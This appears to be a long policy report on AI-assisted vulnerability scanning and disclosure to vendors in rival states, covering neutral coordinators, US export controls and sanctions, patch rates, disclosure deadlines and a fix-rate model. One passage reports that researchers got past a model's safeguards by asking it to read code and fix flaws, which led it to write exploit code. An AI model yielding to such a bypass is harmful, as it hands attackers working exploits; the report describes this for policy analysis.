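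The next attempt went better: in 2011 Beresford found flaws in similar software from Sunway, a Beijing company, and Sunway issued patches after working with the US government's response team for industrial systems and CNCERT/CC's database of vulnerabilities, China's national one. Relations between the two governments have worsened a good deal since then. Reporting a flaw through CNCERT/CC also informs the Chinese state before users are safe, so a cautious finder would probably try the vendor first.

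### The case for a neutral body

A coordinator based in Switzerland or Singapore might look neutral to both the United States and China, while one in Washington, Beijing or an allied capital would not. If it sent Cisco and Huawei the same kind of report with the same deadline, each company could see that the other got no special treatment. The coordinator could then publish its findings on schedule without appearing to take sides.

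A neutral body paid for by several governments could also be steadier, because a change of policy in one of them would do less damage. American funding for the CVE catalogue, which the whole world uses, nearly lapsed in April 2025 before CISA extended the contract. The White House order that took Mythos offline in June was just as disruptive.

But neutrality is hard to keep. FIRST, a worldwide association of security response teams, exists partly so that teams from different countries can talk. It is an American non-profit, and in 2019 it suspended Huawei because of US export controls. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. A new body would need to be based in a country whose laws left it freer to deal with everyone, and even then its donors might object.

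It would also have no model of its own, so it would have to rent one that Washington could cut off or use a weaker open-weight one. Every major intelligence agency would want to break into it to learn about unfixed flaws. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* warns that each extra party that knows about an unfixed flaw "raises the odds it will leak".

Slow decisions could be just as harmful. In March the security firm Mandiant reported that attacks on new flaws came an average of seven days before the patches did. If a committee of governments had to approve each report, attackers might start using a flaw before the vendor heard about it.

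Most of these objections are weaker if the body only carries reports. Anthropic or Google could run the scan, pay for triage and encrypt the report so that only the vendor could open it. The neutral body would confirm who sent the report, make sure it arrived, and give every vendor the same deadline. It would not need an AI model, or a committee to approve each case. Anyone who broke in would learn which vendors had flaws, but not what the flaws were. The body might not have to write much software either, because Akrites plans to release its platform for anyone to use.

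However, the body couldn't vouch for a report it hadn't read. If the vendor disputed the flaw, one side would have to show the body the report. The arrangement also wouldn't stop the US government from asking the developer for its findings. To prevent that, the scan would have to run outside American jurisdiction, which for now probably means using a weaker model.

No existing organisation passes all five tests.

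| Operator | Strongest model | Lawful access to code | Money for triage | Believed by a rival-state vendor | Findings safe from its own government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer, such as Anthropic | Yes | Open source, and closed products with authorisation | Yes, but with a long queue | Doubtful | No |
| Other software company, such as Trend Micro | Only by renting it | Open source and products it buys | Yes | Sometimes | No guarantee |
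| Foundation, such as Apache | Only as a gift | Its own projects | Partly | Yes, by its own projects | No guarantee |
| National agency, such as CISA | Through developers | Open source and products it buys | If lawmakers fund it | Unlikely | No |
| Neutral body, not yet created | No | Depends on the host country | Needs sponsors | Most likely | Depends on the host country |

Until there is a neutral organization to carry the reports, the best available option is probably for an American developer to run the scan and JPCERT/CC to deliver the report. A Chinese vendor wouldn't consider JPCERT/CC neutral, because Japan is an American ally. But the vendor could check the message with JPCERT/CC, which China's coordinator has dealt with for years.

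## What export controls and sanctions allow

An American developer that writes a bug report for a Chinese vendor must obey US export law even if JPCERT/CC delivers the report. US export controls cover software and technical information as well as goods, and they still apply when an item passes through a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls and may require a licence because of what an item is or who will receive it. It has largely exempted bug reports from the controls based on what an item is, but a report to a company on an American blacklist can still need permission. The rules for AI models are much less settled.

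### The June order against Fable and Mythos

The government's June order restricting two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, took them offline and lasted 18 days. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check its users' nationality in real time.

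Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government had heard about it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it then tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. According to S&P Global, the head of BIS told Congress that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks.

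Vendors would also want the model for reading code and fixing flaws. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had seen Amazon's findings, said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. The signatories argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They also appealed to America's lead in AI, so their letter offers little support for giving the models to Chinese vendors.

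Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It can also tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. According to Just Security, Commerce has often used these private notices ("is informed" letters) to restrict chip exports to China. But it had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether Commerce had followed the notice process the act requires.

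It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Someone who queries Fable gets an answer and never sees the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce could cite the risk that users will copy the model through distillation, but that this argument probably wouldn't work. People can similarly reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet Commerce doesn't count giving a compiled program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That comparison assumes that reconstruction is slow and difficult, which is less true now that AI models can do it.

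An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. A week later Commerce withdrew the order. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". As Spencer Fane points out, the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no appeal. Anthropic would therefore be unwise to start scanning code for Chinese companies without asking Commerce first, even if the regulations allow it.

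### Who can use the models now

There now appears to be no general American rule requiring a licence before a foreigner can query an American model. BIS created a control on model weights as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule but never enforced it. BIS formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

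The same November rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the aim is to stop those companies from training advanced models on American chips abroad. A router maker that only wanted its firmware scanned would probably use far too little computing power to be affected.

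The developers' own terms are stricter. Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable would return to "users globally", but it still bans use inside China and by Chinese-owned companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes Russia on its list of supported countries. A Chinese or Russian vendor that wants one of these models therefore has to persuade the developer to grant access before the Commerce Department's rules become relevant.

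### Why most bug reports need no licence

Export rules on hacking tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 governments that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive civilian technology. Each government controls the listed items under its own law. The lists cover tools for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", which is roughly software that gets past a computer's defences, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. A detailed bug report can contain some of that knowledge. In 2017 the members agreed to exclude technical knowledge shared for "vulnerability disclosure", and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later added the exclusion to American rules.

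The American definition of vulnerability disclosure covers finding a flaw, reporting it to whoever is responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analysing it with them, as long as the aim is to resolve it. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) gives software developers, bug bounty organisers and computer emergency response teams as examples of suitable recipients. Because the definition includes analysis, a finder can keep working on a flaw with the vendor after sending the first report.

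BIS also says that a researcher who privately sends an exploit to a vendor outside the United States, with no plan to publish it, does not need permission. The control list doesn't cover the exploit or the description of the flaw. It does cover knowledge of how to develop intrusion software, unless the finder shares that knowledge with the vendor to get the flaw fixed.

Some hacking tools remain controlled, such as a platform built to deliver many different exploits. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets exporters send these tools abroad without applying for a licence if they meet certain conditions. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* allows exports to private companies in China and Russia for vulnerability disclosure, but not to "government end users" there.

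Besides ministries, that term covers anyone acting on a government's behalf, and any telephone company or internet provider in which the government controls at least 25% of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. China's big state-owned telephone companies therefore count as government. The same test applies to transport companies and some arms sellers, but not to makers of ordinary electronics, so a partly state-owned camera maker might not count as government if it was not acting for the state.

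CNCERT/CC, China's national response team, almost certainly counts as a government end user. The exception includes national response teams in a few friendlier countries, but not China's. A finder could probably still send CNCERT/CC an ordinary report, because the control list doesn't cover the flaw or the exploit, but the finder would need a licence to attach a controlled tool.

The exception also does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool to break into other people's systems. This could worry a finder who knows that Chinese law requires vendors to share flaws with the state. But a typical report does not need the exception, because it contains only a description, a file that triggers the flaw and perhaps a patch.

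The export regulations do not cover published information, so a finder could, for instance, send a listed company a link to a public advisory. It is safer to do this after a fix exists. Posting every flaw online on the day it is found would also avoid these rules, but it would be the most dangerous way to tell the vendor.

### What BIS allowed for Huawei

The exemption for bug reports is less useful when the recipient is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send most listed organisations anything the export regulations cover, even ordinary items that unlisted Chinese companies can receive freely. BIS says exempted bug information usually becomes one of these ordinary items. A finder could therefore need a licence to send a listed company the same report that they could email to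 an unlisted Chinese vendor without one.

BIS faced this problem when it put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019. Millions of people were using Huawei phones, and many rural American telephone companies ran on its equipment. BIS quickly issued a temporary licence that let companies keep supporting existing networks and phones. The licence also separately authorised "Cybersecurity Research and Vulnerability Disclosure" (BIS, 2019).

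BIS extended the temporary licence several times, and in March 2020 it asked the public whether to continue. All thirteen companies and trade associations that replied wanted to keep it. One warned that stopping security updates for Huawei devices "would create an enormous gap in security". Twelve individuals and anonymous commenters strongly criticised Huawei, and many wanted the licence to end at once.

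In August 2020 BIS let the licence expire but made the part on vulnerability disclosure permanent, as a footnote to the Entity List. BIS had decided that telling Huawei about its security flaws was good for Americans, and its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) argues that the footnote will "further U.S. national security". The footnote is the best official precedent for outside scanning. BIS was plainly not being lenient towards Huawei, because the same rule added 38 more of its affiliates to the list.

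The permission lets companies tell Huawei about flaws in items that Huawei owns, possesses or controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions Aims to Close Loopholes*. The disclosure must be part of continuing security research that is critical to keeping an existing, fully working network reliable. A later notice, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List; Correction*, explains that the network must belong to a third party, such as a telephone company, and serve that party's customers.

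A flaw in a Huawei router that a British broadband company supplies to its customers fits this description well. A flaw in a Huawei phone bought in a shop fits less well, and a flaw in an unreleased product does not fit. BIS called the footnote permanent, but BIS can change the list without asking for comments, so a finder should read Huawei's current entry before relying on the footnote.

BIS wrote the footnote only for Huawei and its affiliates, so Hikvision, which has been on the list since October 2019, can't rely on it. The distinction is hard to justify on security grounds, since an unfixed flaw in a Hikvision camera is as dangerous to its owner as one in a Huawei router.

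In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to unlisted subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended that rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until then, a finder may be able to send a report to such a subsidiary without a licence, but could need one if the suspension lapses.

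### Free help and financial sanctions

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces sanctions, which are a separate body of law from export controls. When OFAC blocks a company, Americans generally may not send it money or goods, or do any work for its benefit. Most companies on the Entity List are not blocked, but some are, such as the Russian security firm Positive Technologies, which OFAC blocked in 2021.

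Sanctions, unlike the export regulations, control services. Free work can still be a service, so an American developer can't avoid the sanctions rules by not charging. BIS exempts bug reports from export licensing, but it warns in the same answers that sanctions may impose requirements of their own.

A short report is most likely to be allowed. Congress has barred the president from using the main sanctions law to restrict "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this protection covers materials that already exist. A public advisory therefore has a good claim to protection, stronger than that of a private report written for one company.

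Suggesting a patch is riskier than only describing the flaw, because the finder has done some of the vendor's engineering. Weeks of calls with the vendor's programmers to test fixes would very likely count as a service. A developer that wanted to help a blocked company could only describe the flaw, or ask OFAC for a licence to do more.

Sanctions on Russia also cover certain cloud-based services, so they can affect companies that OFAC has not blocked. Providing a hosted scanner to a Moscow software company would need a careful legal check even if the company were not on any list.

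### Three cases

The table applies these rules to a vendor in China under three legal statuses. It covers only American export controls and sanctions, not copyright or licence limits on reverse engineering, and it is not legal advice.

| | On neither list | On the Entity List | Blocked by OFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off report | Permitted | Permitted for some Huawei equipment, otherwise doubtful | Doubtful |
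| Continuing scanning service | Probably permitted | Doubtful | Barred without a licence |
| Model access | Probably permitted, but Anthropic refuses | Doubtful, and Anthropic refuses | Barred without a licence |

Suppose Anthropic finds a flaw in the firmware of a router maker that is on the Entity List but is not part of Huawei, and sends the company one report. The export regulations cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A warning that the login page accepts any password hardly seems to qualify, so a bare warning is probably safe. A patch, or a program that triggers the flaw, is software, and Anthropic should apply for a licence before sending either. Sending them through JPCERT/CC wouldn't avoid the restriction, which also covers items that reach a listed company through another country.

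A continuing service raises the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic could scan the firmware on its own servers without a licence, since BIS says that running a security tool from an American server is not an export. Only the findings would go abroad, but hundreds of suggested fixes, release after release, would start to look like help with developing the company's products, which the Entity List exists to prevent. BIS could refuse a licence on that ground, and its policy for the Huawei affiliates it added to the list in 2020 was to presume refusal.

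Export law restricts model access less clearly than one might expect. Under BIS's older advice, a listed company that queries Mythos over the internet receives no export, so the Entity List wouldn't apply. Under the reasoning of Lutnick's June letter, that access would need a licence. Transferring the model's weights would almost certainly need one under either view. For now, Anthropic's own terms are the main barrier to the router maker using Mythos.

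Read literally, the rules could let a listed company query a powerful hacking tool, while an American might need permission to send that company a patch. Commerce would surely act before any such query happened, as it did in June. BIS could remove the need for permission to send patches by extending Huawei's footnote to every company on the Entity List and dropping the condition that the flaw must affect a telephone company's network.

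## How often vendors answer and fix

Even a lawful and accurate bug report protects users only once it has reached the vendor, someone has acknowledged it, the vendor has released a fix, and users have installed it. People often treat these four steps as one. When Anthropic announced in May that it had "disclosed" 1,596 flaws in open-source software, it meant only that it had told the maintainers. As far as Anthropic knew, they had fixed 97 of the flaws.

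### Replies and patches

By 2 November Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them (71%) and patched 629 (12%). The share patched had doubled from 6% in May, even though the number of reports had more than tripled.

The acknowledgements show that most reports reach somebody, but little else. Anthropic counts any response from a maintainer, so a reply saying the maintainer is too busy for now counts the same as a promise to fix the flaw within a week. Some maintainers also release a fix without replying.

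Most of the reports were new when Anthropic published its May figures, which could explain the small number of patches. Patrick Garrity's counts in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* imply that more than four in five reports were less than six weeks old at the time. Garrity is a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the number of patches "weird" and suspected that something was wrong with the data, but the age of the reports is a simpler explanation.

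The 12% in November isn't a final fix rate either. Many reports were still within their deadlines. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic can count only the fixes it knows about. Anthropic also tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch, so some maintainers are working through their reports a few at a time. Others are overloaded, and even curl's well-organised team needed more time for its November batch.

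But time alone won't close the gap between reports and patches. Anthropic had sent about 1,600 reports by 22 May, so by 2 November the recipients had had more than five months to act on them. Even if every one of the 629 patches fixed a flaw from those early reports, about 60% of the early reports would still be unpatched. The real share is probably higher, because some of the patches must have fixed flaws that Anthropic reported later. It could be lower if many of the early reports were duplicates that Anthropic has since withdrawn, or if maintainers fixed many flaws without announcing it.

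Slow reporting is also risky. In a follow-up around the end of August, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If a maintainer or another researcher can find a flaw while Anthropic's report waits in a queue, an attacker can find it too.

Garrity also found that, among the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Maintainers who find that several "critical" reports describe modest bugs will probably take longer to open the next one.

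### From patch to protected user

Finders know least about whether users install the fix. Project Zero's public list of reports has a column for the date when the first known user's device got the fix. That date was unknown for 46 of the 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had closed by 3 November.

Part of the difficulty is that many of these flaws were in components. Adobe, for example, fixed several in a toolkit that other companies use to handle raw photographs. Each of those companies has to put the repaired version into its own product before its customers can install the fix. A Chinese router maker has to do the same when an open-source component it uses is repaired.

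Even organisations with money and staff are struggling to patch their systems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches for flaws that Mythos had found. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggests that hurried patches were breaking systems. People who own cheap routers don't have this kind of help, and will probably get a fix only if the router installs it automatically.

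### What deadlines can do

A finder can't order a vendor to fix a flaw, but it can give the vendor a reason to by promising to publish the flaw on a set date. If the vendor still doesn't act, users at least learn that they should protect themselves, but attackers learn about the flaw at the same time.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cuts the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for all others. The change applies to reports sent from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Anthropic reasons that the old norms were based on the assumptions that "fixes moved at human speed" and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. AI models can now help write fixes,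 and Anthropic increasingly sees different finders discover the same flaws.

Under the policy, Anthropic may give a vendor 14 more days if the vendor asks and is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, with a possible seven more. For software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, Anthropic will work out a timetable with the vendor. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

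Severity now matters more, because the vendor has either 30 or 45 days depending on how severe the flaw is. When Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic will usually defer to the maintainer. That is sensible, because Claude often rates flaws too highly, but it also lets a reluctant vendor gain two weeks by calling a serious flaw moderate.

OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for disclosing bugs. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls this approach "developer-friendly" and argues that AI will find more complicated bugs, which may take longer to fix properly. Under its policy, OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It can publish without consent in several situations, such as when it can't reach the vendor or thinks the vendor is unlikely to act. In those situations it may notify a government agency or response team instead of the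 vendor. A Chinese vendor would have good reason to worry about who judges it unlikely to act, and on what evidence.

| Finder | Deadline before publication | Wait between a fix and full technical details |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports sent before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports sent from 2027 | 30 or 45 days | 30 days |
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | None fixed | None fixed |
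| VulnCheck | 120 days | None |

VulnCheck sets the longest deadline in the table, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows no extensions and treats any published patch as publication of the flaw.

Project Zero's list is the best public evidence on how vendors behave under a 90-day deadline. The team lists each report within days of sending it, naming the vendor and the product but not the flaw. For 46 of the 2026 reports, the 90 days had run out by 3 November. Vendors had closed 37 of these on time and three late, and six were still open. Five of the six concerned Google's own Pixel phones and Android system, and one concerned Samsung. Google presumably trusts its own researchers and still missed these deadlines, so a missed deadline is weak evidence of bad faith.

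Going by the same list, a 30-day deadline will probably be hard to meet. Vendors closed only 19 of the 57 reports within 30 days, and 29 within 45. Some may have taken longer because they knew they had 90 days, but they include Apple, Microsoft and Samsung, which have large security teams. A small firmware company would have to be faster than most of them to finish in 30 days.

### The deadlines Anthropic missed

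A deadline works only if vendors expect the finder to keep it. On 9 June Garrity pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were more than 90 days old, and that 168 more would pass 90 days within a month. Anthropic launched its ledger, the public list of hashes for its findings, on 22 May, and Garrity found that it didn't update the ledger until late August.

He also thought the policy contradicted itself. In one place Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner, and in another it would wait 45 days after a patch. These rules are compatible if Anthropic publishes a short notice first and the full technical details later, but a maintainer shouldn't have to guess that. The 2027 policy has similar wording, with shorter periods.

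At the end of August, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its ledger listed 202. Some of the difference may be delay, since Anthropic names a project in the ledger only after the disclosure period ends. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and hadn't checked it enough. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities and benefits when others publish more of it, but anyone can check his counts against the ledger.

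Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Garrity directly. Its closest thing to a reply came on 16 November, when it acknowledged holding serious reports past their deadline. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already remained unfixed past a 90-day deadline.

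Anthropic may have held back 178 unfixed flaws out of kindness to volunteers, and publishing them on schedule could have hurt many users. But leniency is riskier with vendors in rival states. If Anthropic waives a deadline for an American project and then enforces one against a Chinese company, the company will assume the reason is political. A longer deadline for every vendor would be easier to defend than a short one with unannounced exceptions.

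### How Chinese vendors have responded

Nobody appears to publish fix rates for Chinese or Russian vendors as a group. One of the most useful public records comes from Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the American network company Cisco. By 2023, Talos had spent about five years examining 13 routers and sent 141 reports covering 289 flaws. Of those reports, 83 went to six companies with Chinese roots: InHand (23), Milesight (22), TCL (17), Robustel (10), ZTE (7) and TP-Link (4). Talos credits the work with "several security fixes from each vendor" but gives no rates.

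Vendors' responses have also varied widely in more recent cases. In October 2025 Cisco Talos reported a flaw in Hikvision's face-recognition terminals, which unlock doors for people they recognise. The terminals copied part of an incoming message into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit, so an attacker on the same network could take one over with a single packet. Hikvision released a fix 83 days later, according to Talos' *Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co., Ltd. Face Recognition Modules SADP XML parsing* (2026). In its notice, Hikvision credited the Talos researcher by name, along with two independent researchers who had reported a different flaw in its cameras and recorders.

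The Chinese vendor Hikvision had been on the US Entity List for six years when Cisco, an American company, found a flaw in its firmware, reported it privately, and got it fixed. This is what outside scanning is supposed to do. The advisory doesn't state whether Cisco needed a licence.

TP-Link, a router maker that began in Shenzhen and now runs its international business from California, has become more reliable. In 2018 it took 144 days to fix four flaws that Cisco Talos had reported, and sent Talos a trial version of the fix during that time, according to Softpedia's *RCE, information disclosure, and DoS issues fixed by TP-Link*. In 2026 Talos published ten flaws in TP-Link's Archer AX53 router and then eight more, and TP-Link had patched all 18.

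Tenda, a Shenzhen maker of cheap routers, did much worse. Talos found that the phone app for one Tenda router sent the administrator's password unencrypted across the local network. Talos reported the flaw on 30 April 2025 and had asked for a response six times by late July. The timeline in Cisco Talos' *Tenda AC6 V5.0 Tenda App Router Authentication cleartext transmission vulnerability* (2025) shows no reply and no patch, and Talos published the flaw 112 days after reporting it. The next day, Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Tenda AC6 V5.0 AC1200 Smart Dual-band WiFi Router* (2025) listed nine flaws in that router.

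The coordinator CERT/CC had no more success with Tenda. In July 2026 it disclosed a flaw in five versions of the company's router firmware. If a user entered the wrong administrator password, the router checked it against a second, hidden one. Tom's Hardware's *Hidden backdoor in Tenda routers goes unpatched as company ignores warnings* reports that CERT/CC had contacted Tenda and heard nothing. It is unclear whether someone put the second password there on purpose or forgot to remove it. Publication still helped owners somewhat without a patch, because CERT/CC advised them to turn off remote management.

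| Vendor | Who reported | Flaws in the sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Cisco Talos, 2025 | 1 | Fixed in 83 days |
| TP-Link | Cisco Talos, 2018 | 4 | All fixed in 144 days |
| TP-Link | Cisco Talos, published 2026 | 18 | All fixed |
| Tenda | Cisco Talos, 2025 | 1 | No reply or patch after 112 days |
| Tenda | CERT/CC, 2026 | 1 | No reply or patch at publication |

These samples are far too small to support a fix rate for China. Talos also chose the products, often for their popularity, and the vendors that fix flaws may be the ones with enough staff to run a security team. The record outside the table is just as mixed. Huawei fixed everything that the Banbury centre reported in 2020, though it had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. The Chinese-backed chip designer Imagination closed the four reports on Project Zero's 2026 list in 84 to 101 days. In Russia, Igor Pavlov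 took about two months to fix the 7-Zip flaw that Trend Micro reported.

Western vendors also leave flaws unpatched. In the same week as the Tenda case, CERT/CC disclosed a flaw in HP's Deskjet 2800 printers that HP had not patched, according to SecurityWeek. Whether a flaw gets fixed seems to depend more on the company than on its country, so a finder should check how a vendor has handled past reports before spending money on a large scan. If there is no record, the finder could send one well-documented report and wait for the reply before searching for more flaws.

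Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. Its *Upcoming Advisories* lists the vendor, report date and deadline for every flaw awaiting publication, and one version contained 697 flaws. Researchers could get better data on how quickly each vendor responds by saving the list each week for a year and matching it to the published advisories.

Hikvision's 83-day fix would have met Anthropic's old deadline. Under the new one, Anthropic would by default publish a flaw that severe about seven weeks before the fix, or five weeks before it if Hikvision got an extension. That would be unfair to a vendor that did what the finder asked. Firmware takes longer to repair than a web page because the vendor may have to build and test the fix for dozens of models, so Anthropic's exception for hard-to-deploy software ought to cover device makers that reply and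 can show progress.

### What notification experiments found

Individual cases can't show whether a vendor would have fixed the flaw anyway. Two experiments from 2016 addressed this by comparing people who received a warning with a control group. The recipients ran websites and networks, so they had to update or reconfigure their own systems, which is usually easier than repairing a product. The experiments are also ten years old, but they are still useful for learning how to get a warning read.

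Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, warned thousands of network operators about three kinds of problem, including industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. They varied the recipient, the amount of detail and the language, then monitored the systems for several weeks. Writing directly to the network's listed contact, with the details in the message itself, worked best, but even then most recipients did nothing. Going through national response teams worked less well. Neither translating the message into the local language nor sending reminders clearly helped.

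In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues started with more than 44,000 vulnerable websites and sent 35,832 reports through several channels, including the sites' own email addresses, hosting companies and response teams. Only 2,064 reports (5.8%) reached the person responsible. When an owner read the report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable, only slightly fewer than in the control group.

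The main obstacle in Stock's experiment was getting the report delivered. Anthropic's 71% acknowledgement rate suggests that a careful finder can largely overcome this, at least for open-source projects, which usually have a public address and an active maintainer. Anthropic's patch rate suggests that fixing the flaws is now the greater obstacle.

Li's result on response teams is some evidence against sending every report through JPCERT/CC. But those teams had to forward warnings in bulk to people they might never have dealt with, which is much harder than passing one confirmed report to a company that JPCERT/CC can telephone. A finder could also write to the vendor directly, which worked best, and name JPCERT/CC as a place to check that the message is genuine. The finding on language is harder to apply, because a Shenzhen company with few English-speaking engineers might well benefit from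 a report in Chinese, and an AI model can translate one for almost nothing.

### Estimating how many flaws get fixed

A simple formula puts these stages together:

fixes = flaws present × share of code reached × share detected × share reported × share fixed

The shares multiply, so one very low share can cancel good results everywhere else. The table applies the formula to software with 100 serious flaws. All the values are assumptions, some guided by evidence from real scans.

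| | Open-source library, outside scan | Closed router, outside scan, vendor answers | Closed router, outside scan, vendor never answers | Closed router, vendor scans its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of code reached | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Share detected | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Share reported | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Share fixed | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
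| **Flaws fixed** | **16** | **14** | **0** | **45** |

For the library, the calculation is 100 × 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 16. An outsider can read all the code (1.0), and a strong model is assumed to find half the flaws in it (0.5). The 0.8 is the assumed share of findings that the finder checks and sends. Anthropic currently reports a much smaller share of its candidates, so this figure depends on someone giving the library priority. The 0.4 is roughly the largest share of Anthropic's early reports that maintainers can have patched, by Anthropic's own count.

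For the router, the calculation is 100 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 14.4. The share of code reached is 0.8 because the outsider can't read the vendor's cloud service or anything it can't decrypt. The 0.25 is roughly the share of Microsoft's later fixes that the models found in the Windows kernel test. It could be too low, because a router's firmware may be easier to search than Windows. The 0.9 is for a vendor that responds as TP-Link did in 2026, with a small allowance for flaws it disputes. For a vendor that behaves like Tenda, that share and the result would both be close to zero, however good the model is.

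A vendor that scans its own source code does about three times as well as the outsider, with 100 × 1.0 × 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 45. It reads all the code, the model works from source, and the vendor can tell its own staff to fix the flaws without having to send a report to anyone else. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), while open-source maintainers have patched 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. "Security issues" probably covers much more than software flaws, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is consistent with what Claude Security's customers have achieved with their own code.

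Sharing the model with the library's maintainers has little advantage over an outside scan, because both they and the outsider have the same code and the maintainers lack the time to fix what either finds. If they ran the model themselves, they would fix 100 × 1.0 × 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 20 flaws instead of 16. Paying someone to help write fixes would do more for them. If that raised the share fixed from 0.4 to 0.8, the outside scan alone would lead to 32 fixes.

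For the router maker, most of the benefit comes from scanning the source code. If it let an outside scanner read the source, as Huawei did at Banbury, the result would be 100 × 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36, which is much closer to 45 than to 14. Hosted scanning could come even closer to 45, because the findings go straight to the vendor's engineers. The vendor doesn't get to direct the model in either case. The main reason for the router maker to have the model itself is therefore that it is unwilling to show anyone its code.

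The formula leaves out how quickly fixes arrive and how many devices install them. A fix after 30 days is worth more than one after 300, and if only half of the routers install their updates, the fixes help only half of the owners. The formula also treats the shares as independent, though the flaws that are easiest to find may also be the easiest to repair.

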